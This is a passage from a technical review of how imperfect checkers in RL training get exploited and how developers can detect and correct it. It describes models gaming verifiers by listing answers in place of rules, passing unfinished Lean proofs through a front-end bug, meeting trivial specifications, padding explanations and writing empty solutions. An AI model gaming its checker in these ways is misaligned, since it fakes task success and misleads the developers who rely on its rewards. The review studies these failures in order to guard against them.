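Developers rarely have a true checker, and Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the records of a training run are not enough on their own to find a checker's errors. They study a checker that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call accepted errors. If p is the share of all responses that the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then the share of all responses that are correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the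 average reward rises but the correct share falls from 40% to 36%.

Their condition for q to grow compares the changes to the model's parameters that would make each kind of response more likely. Write s for the change that most quickly raises the log-probability of a group of responses. Then q grows when

(s_error − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q × |s_error − s_correct|² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. This could happen if a confident tone helps a response pass and is most common among accepted errors. If the term is negative, learning the task tends to make accepted errors less common. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so errors that are already common are more likely to become more common. In a simple simulation, correctness rose when 10% of accepted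 responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell when 50% were.

Training updates depend on the responses and the checker's verdicts, but not on whether the verdicts are right. If a checker accepts the 16/64 trace, the record contains that trace and a reward of 1, exactly as it would if cancelling digits were a valid method. Even with more verdicts from the same checker, no program can reliably tell from the record alone whether the checker accepted any errors, or which responses contain them, and no adjustment to training can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct responses.

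These proofs do not cover a monitor with outside knowledge. A person who knows arithmetic can read the 16/64 trace and reject step 2, and so can a second program that tests the same method on 16/65. In practice, therefore, some information about correctness has to come from outside the checker.

#### Correcting the training with audits

Moya and colleagues get that information from audits, which establish whether an accepted response is really correct. Their method adds a correction to each training update:

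1. Audit some of the accepted responses.
2. Calculate the change to the model's parameters that would make the audited errors less likely.
3. Remove the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate.
4. Add what is left to the ordinary update.

Step 3 matters because correct and incorrect responses depend on the same parameters, so suppressing one can suppress the other. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so if the correction doesn't change the acceptance rate, any probability it removes from accepted errors must go to accepted correct responses.

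This argument relies on the checker accepting every correct response. Logic-based checkers fall far short of this. Amazon's policy checker, for example, approved only 14.9% of valid answers. With such a checker, the correction can still shift accepted responses from wrong to right, but the model may lose correct responses that the checker rejects. The guarantee also requires audits that cover all the errors the model makes, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the reward for those errors. Partial audits can work if the audited errors resemble the rest. When the method audits a random quarter of accepted responses, it gives each error it finds four times the weight to account for errors in the unaudited responses, which makes the correction noisier.

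The team tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, in a task that involved replacing a series of digits according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the team audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them.

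These are large improvements, but the conditions were favourable. The errors were all of one kind, and a program could audit them perfectly. The team had also taught the model to make them beforehand, using a set of examples, 30% of which were accepted errors. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would be expensive if people had to do it. With 1,000 problems, eight responses to each and half of them accepted, one pass through the problems would need 1,000 audits.

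### From arithmetic to reasoning

In the arithmetic experiments, "correct" meant a right final answer. If it means sound reasoning instead, the 16/64 trace is a systematic false positive, because an answer key will accept it every time. A path reward that ignores the direction of relations also makes systematic errors, as does a solver that never receives the clause about married children. We can therefore infer little about these cases from the findings on random noise.

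Whether such errors lead to a plateau or a collapse is harder to predict. Cancelling digits usually gives a wrong answer, so checking against an answer key would discourage it over many problems. A shortcut that nearly always gives the right answer could spread without lowering accuracy, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice. The arithmetic study could not detect this damage because it did not score the steps.

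Some systematic errors may also be too inconsistent to exploit. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger work only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit it. A translator that silently corrects a false step only on some attempts might be similarly hard to exploit, though nobody has shown that the 50% figure applies to other tasks. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* covers, incomplete program tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. However, models have learned to exploit some real checkers that had no planted trigger.

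Random errors have been analysed, but according to the survey, no equivalent analysis exists for exploitable errors under group-relative advantages. Moya and colleagues analyse a simpler update that raises the average reward directly. The experiments are also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

The remedies are harder to apply to model reasoning than the warnings are. Occasionally using a true checker and applying the audit correction both require trustworthy labels, which a program can supply for sums and digits. For reasoning steps, the labels would have to come from experts, who often disagree, as ProcessBench's annotators did.

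## Cases in which models satisfied a checker without doing the reasoning

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in their checker. Models have also exploited gaps that nobody planted, much as some learned to raise factuality scores with true but irrelevant statements. In the three cases below, the gap was in the property the checker tested, the software around the checker, and the statement the model had to prove.

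### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A common checker applies the model's answer to the given trains and tests only whether each one gets the right label. Some models just listed the eastbound trains, which passes this test without giving a rule.

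To tell the two apart, the team checked each answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car had a new name. Colours and other attributes stayed the same. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. In the copy, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2:

| | Rule | List |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | A train goes east if it has a red car | train0 goes east, train1 goes west |
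| Original puzzle | Passes: train0 has a red car and train1 doesn't | Passes: both labels are right |
| Renamed puzzle | Passes: t1 has a red car and t2 doesn't | Fails: it contains neither t1 nor t2 |

An answer that passes on the original puzzle counts as a shortcut if the model's answer to the renamed puzzle fails. The test uses only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning traces are hidden.

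Some shortcuts were lists phrased as rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 answered that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have led the model to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the task requires a rule, so the model put its list in that form. The team could not see the model's reasoning, so the evidence does not show which explanation is right.

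#### How often models took the shortcut

The benchmark, SLR-Bench, has 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. Across all models, the team counted 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. (The paper's table implies 41 rather than 40, 459 rather than 458, and 83 rather than 84.) The models classed as not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, took none.

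The following figures are for the 250 hardest puzzles, in levels 16 to 20. The last column adds the first two, so it gives the score that each model would have got without the renaming test:

| Model | Solved with a rule | Shortcuts | Apparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
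| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 73.6% | 77% |

Without the renaming test, GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three models, would have looked the best.

Shortcuts are more common on harder puzzles partly because models find the rule less often there, and a model that finds the rule doesn't need a shortcut. GPT-5-nano accounts for 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts. Its count rose from 37 in levels 6 to 10 to 184 in levels 16 to 20, but the share of its unsolved puzzles on which it took a shortcut rose much less, from 57% to 76%.

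As GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort increased, it solved more of the hardest puzzles with a rule. But among those it left unsolved, the share on which it took a shortcut rose from zero at low effort to 9% at medium and 42% at high. The same explanation therefore does not work for reasoning effort, since the model had less need of shortcuts at higher effort.

#### Evidence that the checker caused the shortcuts

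The comparison of commercial models suggests a link between RLVR and shortcuts, but it can't show that RLVR causes them, because the team had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, which also differ in size and ability. RLVR also doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Two OLMo-3 models, whose RLVR training is public, took none, although OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one copy got its rewards from the ordinary checker and the other from the renamed puzzles. They tracked both scores, each out of 10, in both runs.

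With the ordinary checker, the ordinary score and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero. Since the runs differed only in the checker, this is good evidence that accepting lists caused the model to learn the shortcut.

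This evidence comes from only one pair of runs on a fairly small model, and it doesn't show how the GPT-5 models acquired their shortcuts. The commercial models in the study are of the GPT-5 generation or older, and every result comes from a single benchmark. The results may differ for newer models or other kinds of problems.

The fix in this case is to test for a property that only a real rule has. Renaming requires a second run of the checker but no further output from the model. However, it catches only answers that depend on names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train separately, as in "a train goes east if it has a red car with two wheels, or a blue car with a round load, or …". That answer would still pass after renaming, so the two scores would not differ. Checking the answer on trains that were not in the puzzle would catch many such descriptions.

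### Unfinished proofs that counted as finished

Lean's kernel checks every inference in a proof, so it should be much harder to fool than a checker that compares labels. In 2025, however, a model got credit for unfinished proofs that the kernel had never checked.

DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to write proofs in Lean. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO, rewarding each proof that passed verification. They report that it proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems, and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university competition.

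Soon after DeepSeek released its prover model, Lean users noticed that some of the published proofs left out the essential argument, and they worked out why in a public forum discussion, *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2025). Lean allows a placeholder in an unfinished proof, but its front end, the software that reads a proof, passes it to the kernel for checking and reports problems, normally gives a warning. In the old version of Lean that DeepSeek used, certain proofs made the front end drop both the warning and the theorem. The kernel never received the theorem, and a program that looked only for error messages would count the proof as finished.

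In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a summary for DeepSeek's team, Rute (2025) counted at least three proofs affected by a Lean bug, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench. He stressed that the kernel was not at fault and that newer versions of Lean had already fixed the bug.

#### Effect on the reported results

The faulty proof was in the validation half of miniF2F, so it does not affect the 88.9% score on the test half. One participant in the forum checked the released miniF2F solutions more strictly, and the other 438 all passed.

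The PutnamBench results are less certain. Ren and colleagues also report that a smaller version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 problems that the main model could not, bringing the combined total to 62. Under the heading "skill discovery", they point to the smaller model's frequent use of certain functions for the sizes of finite sets. But both proofs they printed as examples were faulty, and forum members found that at least one of these functions helped to trigger the bug, so the apparent skill was at least partly a way to get faulty proofs past the front end.

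InfoQ's *DeepSeek Launches Prover-V2 Open-Source LLM for Formal Math Proofs* quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, as saying the forum discussion suggested that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". Forum members had grounds to say this only about the two printed proofs, because DeepSeek had not yet published the others.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek corrected its results. A copy of the paper dated July 2025, two months after the discussion, still gives the totals of 49 and 62 and contains the passage on skill discovery. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper about a competing model, lists DeepSeek's main model as solving 47 problems instead of 49. The two faulty proofs do not seem to explain the difference, because Rute attributes them to the smaller model, whose extra solutions were not part of the 49.

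If the bug was present during training, GRPO would have rewarded an unfinished proof as much as a complete one. Nobody outside DeepSeek can be sure that training reinforced exploiting the bug. The smaller model's repeated use of unusual functions that happened to trigger it suggests that training did. But the command that left the placeholder appears in only one of the 439 released miniF2F solutions, although it could have "solved" far more problems.

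#### Requiring confirmation from the kernel

The repair here is to require positive confirmation that the kernel accepted the proof, instead of treating the absence of an error message as success. Rute recommends several checks, which cover different failures:

- **List the axioms behind the theorem.** Lean can show which unproved assumptions a theorem rests on, and a finished proof should use only the standard ones. In this case, Lean would have responded that the theorem did not exist.
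- **Recheck the proof with a separate program.** This is normally the strongest test, but alone it would have missed these proofs. It rechecks the theorems that Lean has recorded, and Lean had not recorded the faulty ones.
- **Compare the result with the original problem.** A program that looks for the required theorem would have found it missing.

Such checks take extra time on every proof, but a forum participant argued that running them takes less work than trying to fix a model after it has learned an exploit.

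*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a code checker that treats a program's printed output as evidence that the program works. A model could earn the reward by printing the expected text without writing the required function.

### Specifications that are too weak

Even a perfect proof is worth little if the statement it proves is too weak. The problem is common in verified programming, where a developer writes a specification, meaning a formal statement of what a program should do, and software proves that the program meets it. The usual notation is:

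{P} C {Q}

A specification can require that if condition P holds before program C runs, then Q holds afterwards. *VerusEval* (2026) notes that every program meets such a specification if P can never be true or Q is always true. The proof is then vacuous. A specification can also be too weak without being vacuous. For example, a sorting program that only has to return a list of the same length can return its input unchanged.

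#### A training run that rewarded returning zero

In his MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used such specifications to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit, so these figures are not the share of programs that passed verification.

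Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out problems that he had logged throughout training. The specification for one, called Cowbell Packing, required only that the result be zero or more. The model's whole program was "result := 0", which meets the specification but does not solve the problem. The specification for another, about the remaining area of a farm, included a function that computed the answer. The model called that function, which gave the right result without the model having to work out the method. Five problems are too few to estimate how much of the 58.1% came from such answers.

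To fix the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on how difficult they were, how faithful their specifications were, and how much of the solution they gave away, and he kept 1,149. In a new run on these tasks, the average reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Weak specifications probably explain some of the drop from 58.1%, but the new set also excluded the easiest tasks and drew on more sources.

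A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, did better on the filtered tasks when it could see the verifier's error messages and make up to four attempts. It solved 5.4% of the problems before training and 31.1% after. Since a language model did the filtering, some of these successes may still depend on weak specifications that the filtering missed.

#### When the model writes the specification

In Tan's experiment, the weak specifications came from the dataset. A model that writes both the specification and the program can make the proof easier by writing a weaker specification. A reward for verification favours a response with a trivial specification that the verifier can prove over one with a demanding specification that it cannot.

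Models write weak specifications even when specifying the problem is the whole task. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested this for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. One problem required pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex's specification checked only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. For a problem that asked for the best rectangle, the model's specification required a valid rectangle but not the best one. These were probably mistakes rather than attempts to game a checker, but a program could exploit them in the same way.

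Weak specifications also get into training data. *ExVerus* (2026) describes a synthetic dataset in which many tasks had conditions that were always true, which the paper treats as a sign of reward hacking. The team had a language model judge each task five times and kept the 67 that passed a majority vote.

The main remedy is to prevent the model from earning a reward by changing the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) does this by setting the specification before training, and it also audits the specification. The audit is essential because a specification can be too weak even if the model cannot change it. Tan's model did not need to change its specification, which required only a result of zero or more.

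Software can do part of the audit. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), researchers in 2001 described an efficient way to detect vacuous specifications, and commercial tools for checking hardware and software designs now do so routinely. Such a test would find a condition that is always true, but not one that is only weak. *SpecAgent* (2026) therefore adds a probe for weak conditions on a program's output. It compares two calls to the same function and has the verifier try to prove that the results must be equal. For the condition "zero or more", the proof fails because one call could return 0 and the other 7. The probe can raise false alarms, because some problems have several right answers. It would also accept a specification that requires a single wrong answer.

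*VerusEval* tests specifications with examples, which should include wrong outputs as well as right ones. The pair 3 and 6 would expose GPT-5.3-Codex's mistake, but the pairs 2 and 4 or 6 and 8 would not, because the weak specification already rejects pairs of even numbers. Whoever chooses the examples therefore has to anticipate the kind of mistake the specification might contain.

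## Testing a checker before and during training

The gaps that Helff and colleagues, the Lean users and Tan described all came to light after training. A developer can find many such gaps earlier, and catch others before they spread, with a procedure like this:

1. Collect traces whose quality is already known, including sound ones.
2. Make copies of the sound traces and add one controlled flaw to each copy, such as a changed number, an unsupported premise or a missing exception. FaithformBench's false versions of valid steps are an example.
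3. Measure how often the checker accepts each kind of flaw.
4. Measure how often the checker ranks a worse trace above a better one.
5. Train a model on the checker for a short pilot run and read what it writes.
6. During the full run, have people audit a random sample of accepted traces at regular intervals.

### False positives by kind of flaw

A single false positive rate averages over flaws that a checker may handle very differently. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports a test of math-verify, an open-source answer checker, on 60 wrong responses. The checker accepted 10 of them, or 17%. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but was never marked as the final answer. The checker accepted every response with this flaw and no others, so if a model learned to write only such responses, the false positive rate would be 100%.

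The test set also needs correct items. In the same paper, a checker for structured data accepted none of 80 flawed outputs because it could not read any of them. The result looked perfect because the set contained no correct outputs that would have exposed the problem.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two process reward models with 7 billion parameters by altering solutions from ProcessBench or the questions that went with them. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

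| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded, same meaning | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording had little effect on either model's score, which is the correct behavior. But Skywork's score also barely changed when a solution made an unfounded assumption, such as "assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" in a problem that gives no reason to think so. Qwen's average was −0.78, but its score fell sharply for many of these solutions and hardly moved for others. Removing the question also had little effect on Qwen's score, which suggests it might not detect when a sound argument answers the wrong question. Tiwari and colleagues tested this directly by pairing solutions with unrelated questions,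 but their text and table are inconsistent about which model did better.

### Selection error

Selection error is the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two outputs whose true quality differs. A tie counts as half an error. Take three traces:

| Trace | True quality | Checker's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Of the three pairs, the checker correctly ranks A above C and B above C but ties A with B, so its selection error is 0.5/3, or 0.17. A checker that scores at random has a selection error of 0.5.

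Selection error suits GRPO because GRPO uses only the differences between scores in a group. If a checker took 0.2 off every score, each trace's advantage would stay the same, and so would the selection error. Judged by the average error in its scores, the checker would look bad even though the shift is harmless. When traces are labeled only as sound or flawed, selection error equals one minus the AUROC that Kamoi and colleagues used, with AUROC written as a fraction. Selection error is best calculated from pairs of responses to the same problem, since GRPO compares responses in that way.

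Selection error doesn't account for the size of the quality difference, so a swap between traces of quality 0.61 and 0.60 counts as much as a swap between traces of quality 1.0 and 0.2. It also depends on which traces are in the test set.

### An experiment in which true quality is computable

Developers can rarely measure selection error exactly, because they do not know the true quality of a reasoning trace. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute this error exactly. The task uses access rules, which decide whether to allow or block an action by a software agent. Ten features, including the user's role, the tool and the data involved, describe each situation. They have 124,416 possible combinations, and a program can go through all of them.

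The program finds the true reasons for a decision by holding some features fixed and varying the rest. Suppose the only rule is that interns may not send passwords, and an intern's email containing a password has been blocked. If the role and the password stay fixed, the decision is "block" whatever the other eight features are. If either one can vary, some of the resulting emails are allowed. The role and the password are therefore a minimal sufficient reason, meaning that together they determine the decision and neither can be left out.

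The model receives the rules, the situation and the decision, and writes a short explanation. The exact score is the F1 of the features the explanation cites, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites the role, the password, the tool and the user's history has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/2, so its F1 is 0.67.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven worse versions of this checker. They measured each one's selection error on explanations with known citations, and trained Qwen3-4B against each for 150 steps while the exact checker recorded true quality. Before this training, the model scored 0.731 on 96 situations under rules it had not trained on. Where a checker had two training runs, the last column gives their average:

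| Checker | How it differs from the exact one | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | 0 | 0.871 |
| Outcome only | Tests only whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Tests whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.653 |
| Recall only | Does not penalise irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy, 5% / 15% / 30% | Misreads each feature with this probability | 0.043 / 0.143 / 0.308 | 0.821 / 0.663 / 0.641 |
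| Coarse | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.825 |
| Out of date | Lacks one of the rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.858 |
| Language-model judge | A language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The judge's selection error comes from a separate test on the kind of rules used in training, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

#### Padding under the sufficiency check

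If a set of features determines the decision, adding irrelevant features doesn't change that, so the sufficiency check gives full marks to an explanation that cites every feature. In one of the two runs, the checker's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In the other, true quality fell to 0.639.

One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which only three mattered. The sufficiency check scored it 1.00, but its exact score was 0.55 because its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, whereas models trained on the exact score ended at about 4. The explanations also got slightly shorter, so a developer who watched only their length would have missed the extra features.

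#### No learning signal under the outcome check

The prompt already contains the decision, so nearly every explanation states it correctly. The outcome check therefore usually gives good and bad explanations the same score, which is why its selection error was about one half. It also gave GRPO no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps, because all eight explanations in the group got the same reward. True quality went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error.

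The result shows why selection error is not enough by itself. The outcome check had the highest selection error of all but did less damage than the sufficiency check, because it rarely changed the model. A short pilot supplies the missing number, the share of steps in which rewards differ within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues combine the two:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with differing rewards

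Damage is the quality lost relative to training on exact scores. The constant β was 1.81 for checkers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. For one sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, close to the actual damage of 0.20, but the team fitted the constants to these same runs. For the outcome check, the formula gives less than half the actual damage.

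#### Why the language-model judge did no harm

Early in training, the judge's scores were well above the true ones, and the team informally expected the model to exploit the judge. The judge's selection error of 0.090 was evidence against this, since it meant the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly. The trained model ended at 0.865, level with the models trained on exact scores.

This result comes from one run, in which the judge only identified the features an explanation cited and the formula still penalised irrelevant ones. We can therefore infer little from it about a judge that rates the quality of explanations directly.

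#### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, a second small model and several other changes. The sufficiency check did damage in all ten repeat runs, clearly beyond chance in seven. The damage was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and the team tested several technical explanations for the difference without finding the cause. In the first repeat, the formula predicted damage of 0.31 from the sufficiency check, but the measured damage was 0.08. Selection error may help predict the kind of failure, but it can't yet predict its severity.

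The team advises developers to prefer a checker that is too strict over one that is too generous. The original runs only partly support this advice, because the 15% noisy checker, which was too strict on average, harmed performance about as much as the sufficiency check did. The repeats support it better, because the same noise reduced performance by less than 0.02, while the recall-only check reduced it by 0.12.

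All the trained models had about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and damage was measured only on explaining access rules. Training on 14 real public policies failed as a test because the policies' reasons were so simple that the model had little left to learn. Those policies did reveal a problem with the exact score. On five held-out policies, the padding model from the sufficiency run cited nearly every relevant feature (a recall of 0.965), but its precision was only 0.702. Its F1 of 0.779 was still the highest of the six models compared, though not by a significant margin. F1 alone would not have shown the padding, which is a reason to record precision and recall separately.

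### What a pilot run can reveal

A pilot can expose behaviour that nobody thought to include in the test set. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 competition problems, with rewards only from a process reward model. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no wrong steps for the reward model to detect. The earlier tests with altered solutions had not included an empty one.

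The score from a small Skywork reward model rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The problems are very hard for a model as small as the one being trained, so accuracy might have stayed low even with a perfect checker. To test what raised the score, the team had the trained model's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Their average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the original model's solutions. Wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but this does not show that the reasoning improved.

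A pilot run that shows no exploitation of the checker is weaker evidence than one that does, because exploitation can start late. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a language-model judge a planted bias, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its scores. The model learned to exploit the bias during the experiment in six of eight settings. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, so a 100-step pilot would have missed most of these cases.

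Exploitation started earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses over the first 60 steps. Exploitation began by step 116 when the odds were about equal, but after step 450 when they were roughly half as high in successful responses. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that trigger words can spread along with correct work. A developer could make the same comparison in a pilot for any feature they suspect the checker favours.

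### A test on naturally occurring false positives

Most of the errors in these experiments were deliberate. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a widely used checker, the tests supplied with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per problem.

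Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 problems with the same settings. One group earned rewards for passing the original tests and the other for passing the additional ones. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and each group had five runs of 400 steps. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and counted how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones.

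This check required few resources and predicted which problems would be prone to false rewards. On problems where it had found false positives, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The ranking of problems before training also had a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking during training.

The false rewards did little measurable harm. The original tests gave a training reward 8.4 points higher than the additional tests did, but models trained on the additional tests solved only 0.2 percentage points more new problems than those trained on the original tests. The 95% upper confidence limit for this difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. False positives did not become more common over 400 training steps or in an 800-step follow-up with two other models. The untrained models already wrote most of the characteristic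 wrong programs.

The contrast with the sufficiency check is probably due to how general the exploit is. A model can learn once to cite every feature and raise its score in any situation. A weak test accepts a particular wrong program for one problem, and learning to write that program doesn't help with the next. However, Zhang's result covers only small models and short problems, and larger models might find a general way to exploit the same tests.

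#### How hard the hand audit was

A program that passes the original tests but fails the additional ones may still be correct, because the additional tests also contain mistakes. Zhang's first attempt to judge such programs by hand failed because 8 of the 24 verdicts depended on faults in the tests. The replacement also failed, after evidence overturned the labels of 6 of the 20 programs marked as wrong.

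Zhang then classified all 2,821 false positives from the main model under written rules, with a person approving the rules for each problem. As the rules improved, the share judged truly wrong fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. Auditing reasoning traces is harder because auditors cannot run a step to see whether it works. A developer should therefore test the audit itself on traces of known quality before relying on it.

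### How many accepted traces to audit

Suppose people read 100 randomly chosen accepted traces and find no flaws. The share of accepted traces that are flawed could still be about 3%. If the true share is f, the chance that all 100 are sound is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the limit at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

For larger samples, 3 divided by the number of traces is a good approximation:

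| Traces read, no flaws found | Flawed share could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the readers find one flawed trace in 100, the upper limit on the share of flawed traces rises to 4.7%. If 3% of the 4,000 accepted traces in a run are flawed, training rewards bad reasoning 120 times.

The calculation assumes that readers notice every flaw. If they catch only 80%, a clean sample of 100 is consistent with a true share as high as 3.7%. It also assumes that the traces are independent, but errors tend to cluster by problem. Accounting for clustering, the 95% interval for Zhang's 47.6% is 36.4% to 60.5%, whereas treating the 2,821 records as independent would have given roughly 46% to 49%. An audit of 100 traces should therefore draw on as many different problems as possible.

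A random audit can miss a dangerous gap in the checker that the model has only begun to use. If 1% of accepted traces contain a certain trick, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, even if the checker accepts the trick every time. Tests with the controlled flaws are therefore also needed, because they measure how the checker responds to a flaw that is still rare.

The estimate also goes out of date, because it describes only the traces the model was writing when the sample was taken. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an audit at step 60 would have found no exploitation in any setting, but one model began exploiting the judge eight steps later. In nearly all the runs where exploitation appeared, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. Regular audits of moderate size are therefore safer than one large audit at the start. Developers may also want to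 read the highest-scoring traces, where exploits are likely to be concentrated, but adding these to the random sample would bias the estimate.

### Warning signs during training

Several patterns should prompt a developer to look more closely:

- **Checker scores rise while audited quality does not.** *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the resulting graph a scissor curve. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual training charts, which show the reward and how far the model has moved from its original version, cannot reveal this. It takes a separate evaluation that plays no part in the reward.
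- **The outputs whose scores have improved most often fail a trusted check.** The multimodal study recommends tracking this share, because it shows whether training is favouring the errors or merely failing to remove them.
- **One feature becomes common among high-scoring traces.** It might be a phrase, a layout or the number of reasons cited. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation by combining this measure with the gap between the biased and unbiased scores.
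- **Most groups receive identical rewards.** The model may have mastered the problems, or the checker may no longer be able to tell its responses apart.
- **Scores fall after a change that should not matter.** Rewording a trace is one such change, and the renaming test for the train puzzles is another.
- **Responses become short, vague or nearly identical.** The model may have found that making no claims is the safest way to avoid errors.

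None of these signals proves that a model is exploiting the checker, and a noisy audit can produce the first one by chance, but they are reasons to read traces before continuing. An earlier signal may sometimes be available. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) probed coding models during training for the ability to predict what a flawed checker would accept. The resulting score forecast when exploitation would begin and how severe it would be, while visible exploitation was still rare.

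According to its report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi had agents search its training tasks for exploits before training the models of that name, then kept auditing during training because a changing model might find shortcuts that the search had missed. When a language-model grader confirmed an exploit, the training software set that response's reward to zero and recalculated the advantages for the group. This is simpler than the audit-based correction of Moya and colleagues. Xiaomi reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of responses throughout training. That figure excludes exploits the grader missed, and including the grader's verdicts in the reward encourages the model to produce them.
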